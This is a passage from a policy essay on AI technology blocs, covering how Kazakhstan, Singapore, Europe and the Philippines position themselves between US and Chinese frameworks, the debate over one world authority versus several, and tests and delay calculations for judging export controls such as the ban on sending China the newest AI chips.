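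Washington could also try to expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica. As of 9 November, the State Department had not sent its draft letter against dual membership, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. Kazakhstan has some protection because the United States wants its critical minerals. The article describes Kazakhstan's position using the political economist Susan Strange's concept of "structural power", the ability to set the framework in which others operate. Strange argued that weaker states still choose, but from options that others have defined.

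### Singapore delays a decision

Singapore helped to found Pax Silica in December 2025. The declaration was not binding, and Singapore's government hoped it would create opportunities for companies and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. China later invited Singapore to join WAICO.

On 9 September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told Parliament that the government was considering the invitation. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* reports that she saw little point in comparing the two groupings. Singapore would consider each initiative's aims, how it fitted existing commitments and the country's overall interests.

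Caixin Global's claim that Singapore had received the State Department's letter by August is probably wrong. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report from mid-August, describes a draft that Washington had not yet sent. Pressure also came from China, whose officials had offered South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for backing Beijing's framework, according to the South China Morning Post.

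Delay has let Singapore keep using both American and Chinese technology. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, released a regional language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, while the country remained a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. It is hard to say how much technology investment Pax Silica has added, because Singapore was attracting it long before signing. Membership also did not exempt Singapore from the American licence requirement of November.

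### Europe builds its own capacity

The European Union is trying to depend less on both rivals. Its technology package of June 2026 included the Cloud and AI Development Act, and the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same month. Caixin Global calls the package a bet on autonomy. The EU can pursue autonomy while belonging to a bloc only until someone forces it to choose between the two.

Autonomy is expensive. In 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Kazakhstan expects the same number of chips at Ekibastuz. Most of the gigafactories' chips would probably come from Nvidia, so the new centres would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies much more than its dependence on American chips.

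ASML gives Europe leverage that Kazakhstan and Singapore lack. Caixin Global's commentary argues that Europe is handing this leverage to Washington for almost nothing, and that it would be stronger if the EU, not the Dutch government alone, decided how to use it. The leverage is weaker than the commentary suggests, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and the United States could restrict them in retaliation.

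Europe has moved closer to the American group. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, said in mid-November the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*. Few countries could copy Europe's strategy anyway, since it takes a large budget and works best for a country that has its own chokepoint.

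### The dispute over the Philippine site

The sharpest public opposition to a technology bloc has come from the Philippines, where the first industrial hub announced under Pax Silica would cover 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) gives the government's estimate as up to $70 billion of investment and 200,000 jobs. CNA's *Philippines eyes billions in investment from Pax Silica tech hub* reports a more cautious official estimate of at least $40 billion and about 130,000 jobs, with construction starting in 2028. Both estimates imply more than $300,000 of investment per job, so how much Filipinos earn from the factories will depend heavily on who owns them.

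In November thousands of people protested before President Trump's arrival in Manila. The Center for Environmental Concerns, a Philippine campaign group, argues in *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) that the hub would reinforce the country's "subordinate role" as a supplier of resources and industrial sites, while foreign companies and well-connected local ones kept much of the value. It also expects the project to strain water and electricity supplies and to displace farmers and Indigenous people. Padilla's *Part 3* (2026), a critique from the left, adds that tying the country to American supply chains does not guarantee it any technology.

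Some objectors want consultation and openness rather than an end to the project. The mayor of Capas, a town near the site, says he is not against Pax Silica but wants public consultations. A farmer there told CNA that strangers had come with letters and asked residents to sign documents without explaining the plan. Cardinal Pablo Virgilio David called for openness about the agreements and said he did not want the country to become "a mere pawn" in the rivalry of powerful nations, according to Daily Tribune's *David pushes for Pax Silica transparency*.

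President Ferdinand Marcos Jr replied in October that he could not see how the development would endanger local livelihoods, and said it would not threaten ancestral burial grounds. *Int'l solidarity vs Pax Silica* (Umil, 2026) reported that opponents had expected him to sign an agreement during Trump's visit. After the visit, Marcos said nobody had signed a deal and there were no plans for data centres, according to *Marcos Defends Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub* (Ayeng, 2026). His officials point out that the Philippines already exports almost $50 billion of semiconductors and electronics a year, mostly from low-value work such as assembly, and hope the hub will bring better-paid stages of production.

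Many of the feared harms, such as farmers losing their land, could follow from any large industrial estate, whatever the investor's nationality. The objection specific to blocs is that the Philippines would take on some of the danger of a conflict between the United States and China, and might lose other partners, in return for investment that no company is yet bound to make. If Marcos is right that there is no deal, his government can still ask for training, local ownership and the freedom to sell to other customers, but it has already committed the site, which weakens its bargaining position.

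Smaller countries that turned to China would still depend on another country for AI. Beijing presents WAICO as a way to give developing countries access to AI and a say in its rules, and Xi has called for an order that no country dominates. Yet Reuters reported in August that China was considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. Users could keep the weights Chinese developers have already published but could not count on getting future ones.

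### One world authority or several?

A more extreme danger is that one state or company might use AI to gain irreversible control. Some people see separate blocs as protection against this. The economist Bryan Caplan made the underlying argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before the present blocs existed. He observed that twentieth-century totalitarian governments tended to soften after a leader died, and that they suffered from comparison with freer and richer countries. A world government would face no such comparison, and technology might let a regime control who succeeded its leader, or keep that leader alive.

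Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He raised this to 25 percent if the world came to have only one country, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall. These are personal guesses, but the gap between them shows how important he thought it was to have countries outside the regime.

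The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a single authority. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from common materials, and that a few people among billions would have used one. He argues that if research produces a technology like that, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it has very effective policing and a way to make every state cooperate. He accepts that a tyrant could use the same powers.

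A simple calculation shows why the two arguments support opposite conclusions. Suppose that over a century each independent authority has a 10 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny and a separate 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

| Independent authorities | Chance that tyranny covers the whole world | Chance of at least one global disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
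| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 65% |

Having more blocs makes worldwide tyranny less likely, because every authority would have to fail, but it makes a global disaster more likely, because a failure by any one of them could cause it. People who mostly fear permanent oppression should therefore prefer more blocs, and those who mostly fear an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI should prefer fewer.

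The second column assumes that the blocs fail independently. If AI makes surveillance cheap everywhere, they may all become tyrannies for the same reason, or one may conquer the others. Rivalry can even help a tyrant. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates are all totalitarian, and each uses their endless war to control its own people. Two or three large blocs also offer much weaker protection than the nearly 200 countries assumed in Caplan's lowest estimate.

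The third column assumes that a single authority would be as careful as any other. It might be more careful, since it would have no rivals to race. But if it made a catastrophic mistake, no independent government would be left to object or act differently. Bostrom's case also depends on how broad the danger is. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a global threat without a world government, because states had to agree about only one group of chemicals. If AI's worst dangers are that narrow, separate blocs could agree to control them and stay independent in everything else.

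### Futures that nobody chose

Competition between blocs could also gradually take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, without a tyrant or a disaster. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread to nearly everyone without anyone deciding that it should.

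With AI, a bloc that kept people in charge of its army and economy might lose to one that handed control to faster machines. Assadi also considers digital minds that copy and modify themselves to work better. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so good that each community could ignore its competitors. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of appearing if the others fail. The chance that none appears is then 0.7³, or about 34 percent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none appears, its probability is at least 34 percent. To lower this minimum to 5 percent, each would need a chance of about 63 percent.

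Competition does not always win so completely. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably slows their growth. Technology has also changed so fast that no single set of practices has had time to take over. He suspects that this freedom may be temporary, but he does not claim that a future nobody chose must be bad, and he warns that trying to prevent one could create other dangers.

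One of those dangers is the tyranny that Caplan feared. Assadi points out that AI systems could preserve a society's values indefinitely, because they do not age and their owners could copy them exactly and reset them if their goals drifted. A dictator could use them to solve the problem of succession. Strong defences avoid this danger better than a world government does, because they would let several blocs survive without copying whatever the most ruthless one did.

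### Power inside markets and blocs

An open market doesn't guarantee a spread of power either. Buyers everywhere tend to choose the best chip, and the company that sells it can then spend more on designing the next one. This helped Nvidia dominate the market for AI chips, and its dominance gives the American government power over buyers who have no vote in the United States. Alayande and Turobov (2024), in *Technological progress and the new industrial policy*, found that the advantages in AI were concentrated in a few leading countries.

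Blocs may divide that power without spreading it more widely. If the world splits into two blocs with one dominant supplier each, each customer can still use only one supplier. Governments may protect their bloc's supplier from competitors because they see it as a national champion. The strongest member of a bloc can also set the terms for the rest, as the State Department's draft letter would have done.

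Separate blocs therefore protect smaller countries only if those countries can leave their bloc or buy from outside it. Kazakhstan and Singapore use this freedom now. Models of fragmentation suggest that connector countries gain from this freedom while tensions are moderate but lose it when tensions become extreme, which is also when a dominant bloc leader would be hardest to resist.

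## How could one tell which separations are sensible?

Governments generally regard their own restrictions as sensible, so the word is informative only if some restrictions would fail to qualify. Officials and researchers have published several sets of criteria. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) listed four questions that the Biden administration asked about a technology. Was it, or would it become, fundamental to national security? Where was the United States ahead, and where was it behind and open to coercion? Did rivals have immediate substitutes? How large a coalition would support controls on it?

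In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland study, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) ask separately whether a control is desirable and whether it is feasible. They found broad agreement in Washington that tighter controls were desirable, but much less attention to whether the controls would work. In *Degrees of Separation*, Segal, Reynolds and Roberts (2021) judge restrictions by their aims, effectiveness and respect for the rule of law.

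The six tests below combine and extend these criteria.

1. Does the rival need the item for the feared use?
2. Can the government withhold it in fact?
3. How soon can the rival replace it?
4. What can the rival cut off in return?
5. Does the restriction close a safety channel?
6. Can the government reverse it, and on what condition?

The safety question is included because Gallagher and colleagues noticed that officials had given little thought to how denying technology to China and Russia would affect cooperation on shared dangers. The question about reversal draws on a 1979 American law under which some export controls lapsed each year unless the government justified them again.

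If the rival doesn't need the item, or gets it anyway, the restriction has no benefit to justify even a small downside. The answers to the remaining questions show how long the benefit of a restriction lasts and what its downsides are.

### Four restrictions compared

The table applies the tests to four possible American bans: on selling China the newest AI chips, on selling it older chips such as Nvidia's H200, on letting it have American open-weight models, and on exchanging safety research with it.

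| Test | Newest AI chips | Older AI chips | Open-weight models | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the feared use? | Yes for work that takes huge numbers of chips; hardly for a single attack | Partly, since a larger number can do much of the same work | Yes for some cyberattacks | Rarely, though some tests also teach the dangerous skill |
| Can Washington withhold it? | Largely, if allies help and smuggling stays limited | Less, since China already has many | Not once the weights are public | Only the unpublished part |
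| Time to replace it | Probably several years | Replacement has begun, in uncertain quantities | None, since the strongest open models are Chinese | Unknown |
| What can China cut off? | Rare earths, magnets and gallium | The same, plus its own purchases | Its future open models | Its own warnings and test results |
| Does it close a safety channel? | Indirectly, by souring talks and pushing work out of sight | Possibly, since sales could carry inspections | Yes, because Chinese experts could no longer test American weights | Yes, the exchange is the channel |
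| Can Washington reverse it? | Yes in law, but Chinese substitutes would remain | Yes in law, with the same problem | Yes, by allowing publication again | Slowly, because broken contacts take time to rebuild |

The ban on the newest chips does best. Gallagher and colleagues think governments can sometimes control hardware at a chokepoint, but will probably fail if they try to deny others a technology made almost entirely of software. They also expected the most powerful interested parties to consider controls on AI neither feasible nor desirable. But they were treating AI as one technology, and the table shows how much the answers differ between its layers.

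The chip ban's weak points are retaliation and reversal. Retaliation seems to depend partly on how broad a measure is. In September 2025, the "affiliates rule" extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed ones. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) estimates that the rule covered about 20,000 more companies in China. China retaliated by restricting rare-earth exports, and Washington suspended the rule within two months. The narrower ban on the newest chips survived. However, Washington has published no condition that China could meet to end that ban, so it gives Beijing little reason to change its behaviour.

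Older AI chips are harder to judge, because the effect of a ban depends on how many comparable processors China can make. While Huawei's are scarce, each Nvidia H200 sold to China adds to Chinese computing power. Once Huawei's are plentiful, a ban mainly costs Nvidia sales. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, reports in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* the argument that selling the chips funds American research and lets American companies see what Chinese developers are doing. Opponents reply that even these chips would help China train and run models.

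Washington has sometimes charged for access to a technology instead of deciding whether it is too dangerous to export. In August 2025 it required Nvidia and AMD to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China in return for licences, as Chen and Chen (2025) note in *Divergence without divorce*. A fee doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, so either China did not need these chips for anything Washington feared, or Washington was selling exceptions to its own security policy.

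Controls on consumer components are easier to reject. According to Triolo, the most plausible reason for putting the Chinese memory maker YMTC on the Entity List was that it might supply Huawei with storage for devices such as phones, which nobody had identified as a threat. He would lift all controls on memory, but lifting them all would go too far because AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory.

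The attempt to stop China from getting open-weight models fails because China can get them anyway and could replace them if it couldn't. Restrictions on Chinese software inside the United States are different, because the fear is spying or sabotage, and a government can keep a product out of its own ministries. Sullivan gave the example of cars that receive daily software updates from China and send data back.

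A blanket ban on exchanging safety research would not be sensible either, even though a test for a dangerous skill can help people build that skill. Where that risk is serious, Sheehan would have the conversation cover general approaches to testing rather than technical details. He also thinks American officials could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, a chance they would lose if the exchange ended. Restarting it might be slow because, as Xiao (2026) explains in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Western governments often see trust as something that rules and transparency can build, while Chinese officials more often want trust before they cooperate.

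### What are nine months worth?

The case for the chip ban depends on how much time the ban gains. Suppose it slows Chinese AI development by 25 percent for three years, until Chinese chips make up the difference. In those 36 months Chinese developers do 27 months' work, so they end up nine months behind where they would have been. After that, keeping the ban costs American companies sales without lengthening the delay.

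The table compares this ban with three variations. In the second row, China can still buy older American chips, so the ban slows China by only 15 percent. But it also gives Chinese chipmakers less protection, and substitutes take six years.

| Control | Delay after 1 year | Delay after 3 years | Delay after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ban, substitutes after three years | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
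| Milder ban, substitutes after six years | 1.8 months | 5.4 months | 10.8 months |
| Strict ban, but rented chips cancel its effect in the first year | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Strict ban, after which China's own chip industry makes its work 10 percent faster than imports would have allowed | 3 months | 9 months | 5.4 months |

A government that expects the greatest danger within three years should prefer the strict ban, while a government that expects it later might gain more from the milder ban. In the last row, China takes seven and a half years after the substitutes arrive to recover the full nine months. The real controls probably resembled the third row for more than a year, because Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022 but did not restrict rentals until November 2026.

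These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the slowdown. Studies of earlier restrictions found that Chinese suppliers innovated more, so the control probably speeds up the development of substitutes, but nobody knows by how much. The Chinese government was already funding a chip industry before 2022, so only the extra speed can be blamed on the control.

The nine-month delay can help a great deal or hardly at all. As with the lag of open-weight models, it fully protects only defenders who can finish their repairs before it ends. It makes American systems safer only if their developers use the time for safety tests instead of racing one another.

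Washington could also use the time to reduce its dependence on supplies that China can cut off. Nine months would not be enough, since Triolo thinks replacements for the Chinese rare-earth magnets in American missiles are still years away. It would do better to negotiate while China still wants American chips, and to seek limits that inspectors could check. The government should choose between these aims before it imposes the ban, because the delay starts to lose its value as soon as substitutes for the chips arrive.

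### Did the "small yard" stay small?

In October 2024 Sullivan said that "the yard is small" compared with overall trade, and that his government did not want to expand it needlessly. By then, the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List had more than tripled in five years. The table combines figures from BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), Liu (2025), *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move*, and Koren and Spicher.

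| Date | Chinese organisations on the list |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 218 |
| End of 2023 | 787 |
| September 2025 | More than 1,000 |
| September 2025, counting the affiliates rule | About 20,000 more |
| October 2025 to late June 2026 | No additions |

The total grew under both parties. By April 2024 it was more than 5.5 times its level before Trump first took office, according to MUFG's *Tightening the Noose on Export and Licensing Restrictions* (2024), and Biden had added 319 names.

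A count of names is a rough measure, because a small trading company counts as much as Huawei. Listing also does not ban all sales. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved two-thirds of licence applications involving listed Chinese organisations, though only 38 percent by value. The approvals related to Huawei included exercise equipment and office furniture. The controls are not narrow if sellers may need a licence for furniture, even if officials grant it.

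The pause that began in October 2025 followed a trade truce, not a decision that the list was too long. Reuters (2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved in 2025 the listing of DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and other companies, but that the government had not published their names.

The range of controlled goods grew as well. When BIS banned Nvidia's weaker chips in October 2023, it also added more chipmaking tools to its controls and expanded licensing requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024, it limited memory and claimed authority over many more foreign-made products, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

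Evasion is one reason for this growth. Companies can change their names, as a supplier of electronics for Iranian weapons did in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS then has to amend its list. Liu gives the example of Huawei. After the United States listed Huawei, the company sold its Honor phone brand to a consortium that included the Chinese government, and Honor has never been on the list. Congressional investigators cited the sale as a way round the rules, though a company might also sell a business because the rules had ruined it.

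New uses are another reason. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 limits, which officials had written mainly to restrict the training of models. Officials later realised that the chip was very good at running finished models, which was becoming more important, and in April 2025 they required a licence for it.

The other side then retaliates with restrictions of its own. China's export-control and watch lists grew from 39 entries in January 2026 to 136 in June, according to Sinolytics (2026). By then they included 80 Japanese organisations, so the dispute had spread beyond the two rivals.

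Companies have lobbied both for and against export controls. Triolo reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has supported the controls. Chipmakers' lobbying has therefore done more to restrain the growth of export controls than to cause it.

Officials reply that the range of technologies with military uses has widened. BIS points out that governments used to carry out most research on key military technologies, but armies now use the same technologies that companies trade. When the Biden administration tightened the rules in December 2024, Sullivan said it would keep acting as "technology evolves, and our adversaries seek new ways to evade restrictions", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Bloomberg's *Biden trade curbs helped stop another China shock,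 Sullivan says* (2024) reports that critics had by then accused Washington of moving the goalposts.

The officials' defence is convincing when a new rule closes another route to a use that was already restricted. A Chinese developer gets much the same computing power from a chip whether it buys the chip or rents it in Malaysia. BIS could therefore fairly call the rental rule "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But BIS also claims that such rentals had been illegal since 2023, and National Law Review points out that the earlier rule did not expressly mention them. BIS's claim fails Segal and colleagues' rule-of-law criterion, because companies could not have known what they had to obey.

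The defence is weaker for fixed technical limits. According to Triolo, BIS chose 16 nanometres as its threshold for an advanced processor in October 2022, when leading factories had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. A fixed limit covers more ordinary products every year. If performance doubles every two years, a limit that covered only the best chips in 2022 will by 2026 cover every chip with at least a quarter of the best chip's performance.

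### How to keep restrictions narrow

Chinese and American writers have proposed similar-sounding designs. Chen and Chen, writing in a Chinese state-owned newspaper, want "selective safeguards combined with managed interdependence". Each country would protect a few sensitive areas, including military AI and classified data for the United States. Both would keep shared research, common standards and independent audits. Bateman (2022), in *Key Takeaways from “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”*, proposes narrow restrictions in a few strategic areas, along with heavy American investment in research and education.

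They could still disagree about a general-purpose AI chip. Chen and Chen's examples seem to allow its sale, even though the Chinese army could use it. An American official could call the same chip strategic. Chen and Chen's plan would also require much more of Washington than of Beijing.

Triolo would have a standing panel of technical experts help officials review the limits regularly, and would count only the newest one or two generations of chips as advanced. This would stop outdated limits from restricting ordinary products. It would also keep China roughly the same distance behind while its absolute computing power grew. That suits a government worried about relative military strength better than one worried about a dangerous project that needs a fixed amount of compute. Industry experts on the panel would also have a commercial interest in looser rules.

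In CNAS's *Export Controls Will Become More Effective When They Include Plurilateral Controls* (2020), Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, argues that a control by one country encourages foreign companies to make the item and sell it to the rival anyway, unless the item gives an advantage that is not widely available. The countries that make an item should therefore agree on the purpose of a control and enforce it together. Only a few countries make the most advanced chipmaking tools. Congress wrote part of this idea into law in 1988, when it barred the government from keeping a unilateral national-security control on an item that foreign suppliers also offered, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Agreement among allies can also limit the growth of controls, if no member may add items without the others' consent.

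Expiry dates put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction to continue. Under the 1979 law, to extend controls it kept for foreign-policy reasons, the Commerce Department had to send Congress a report each year assessing them against set criteria, as the department's *Foreign Policy Export Controls* describes. Renewal can become routine, but officials at least have to state their reasons.

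The current truce instead puts the expiry date on the suspension of the affiliates rule, rather than on the rule itself, so the rule returns if officials do nothing. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027, in exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

An expiry date on the chip ban might also slow the development of substitutes, since investors in a Chinese chipmaker would have to expect Nvidia's return. This would work only if investors believed the date and if Beijing did not protect the market itself, as it has done by holding back H200 imports. China might also wait for the date to pass. It would have more reason to act if the ban could end early on a condition, such as China accepting inspections of its largest data centres.

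Exempting safety work from restrictions would be the easiest change. Xiao suggests exchanges that could continue despite deep distrust, including information about accidents, technical discussions of misuse and basic safety principles for high-risk uses. Governments could allow these exchanges and fixes for security flaws in advance, so that a dispute over chips would not interrupt them.

The November rule on rented compute exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for online customers, but not safety research. Much safety testing would fall below the rule's threshold of about 750 chips, so a safety exemption would matter more for large experiments, such as training a model to see whether a safeguard still works at greater scale. In return, BIS could require a record of each experiment and a copy of the results. BIS is accepting comments on the rule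 until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, so safety researchers can still ask for an exemption.
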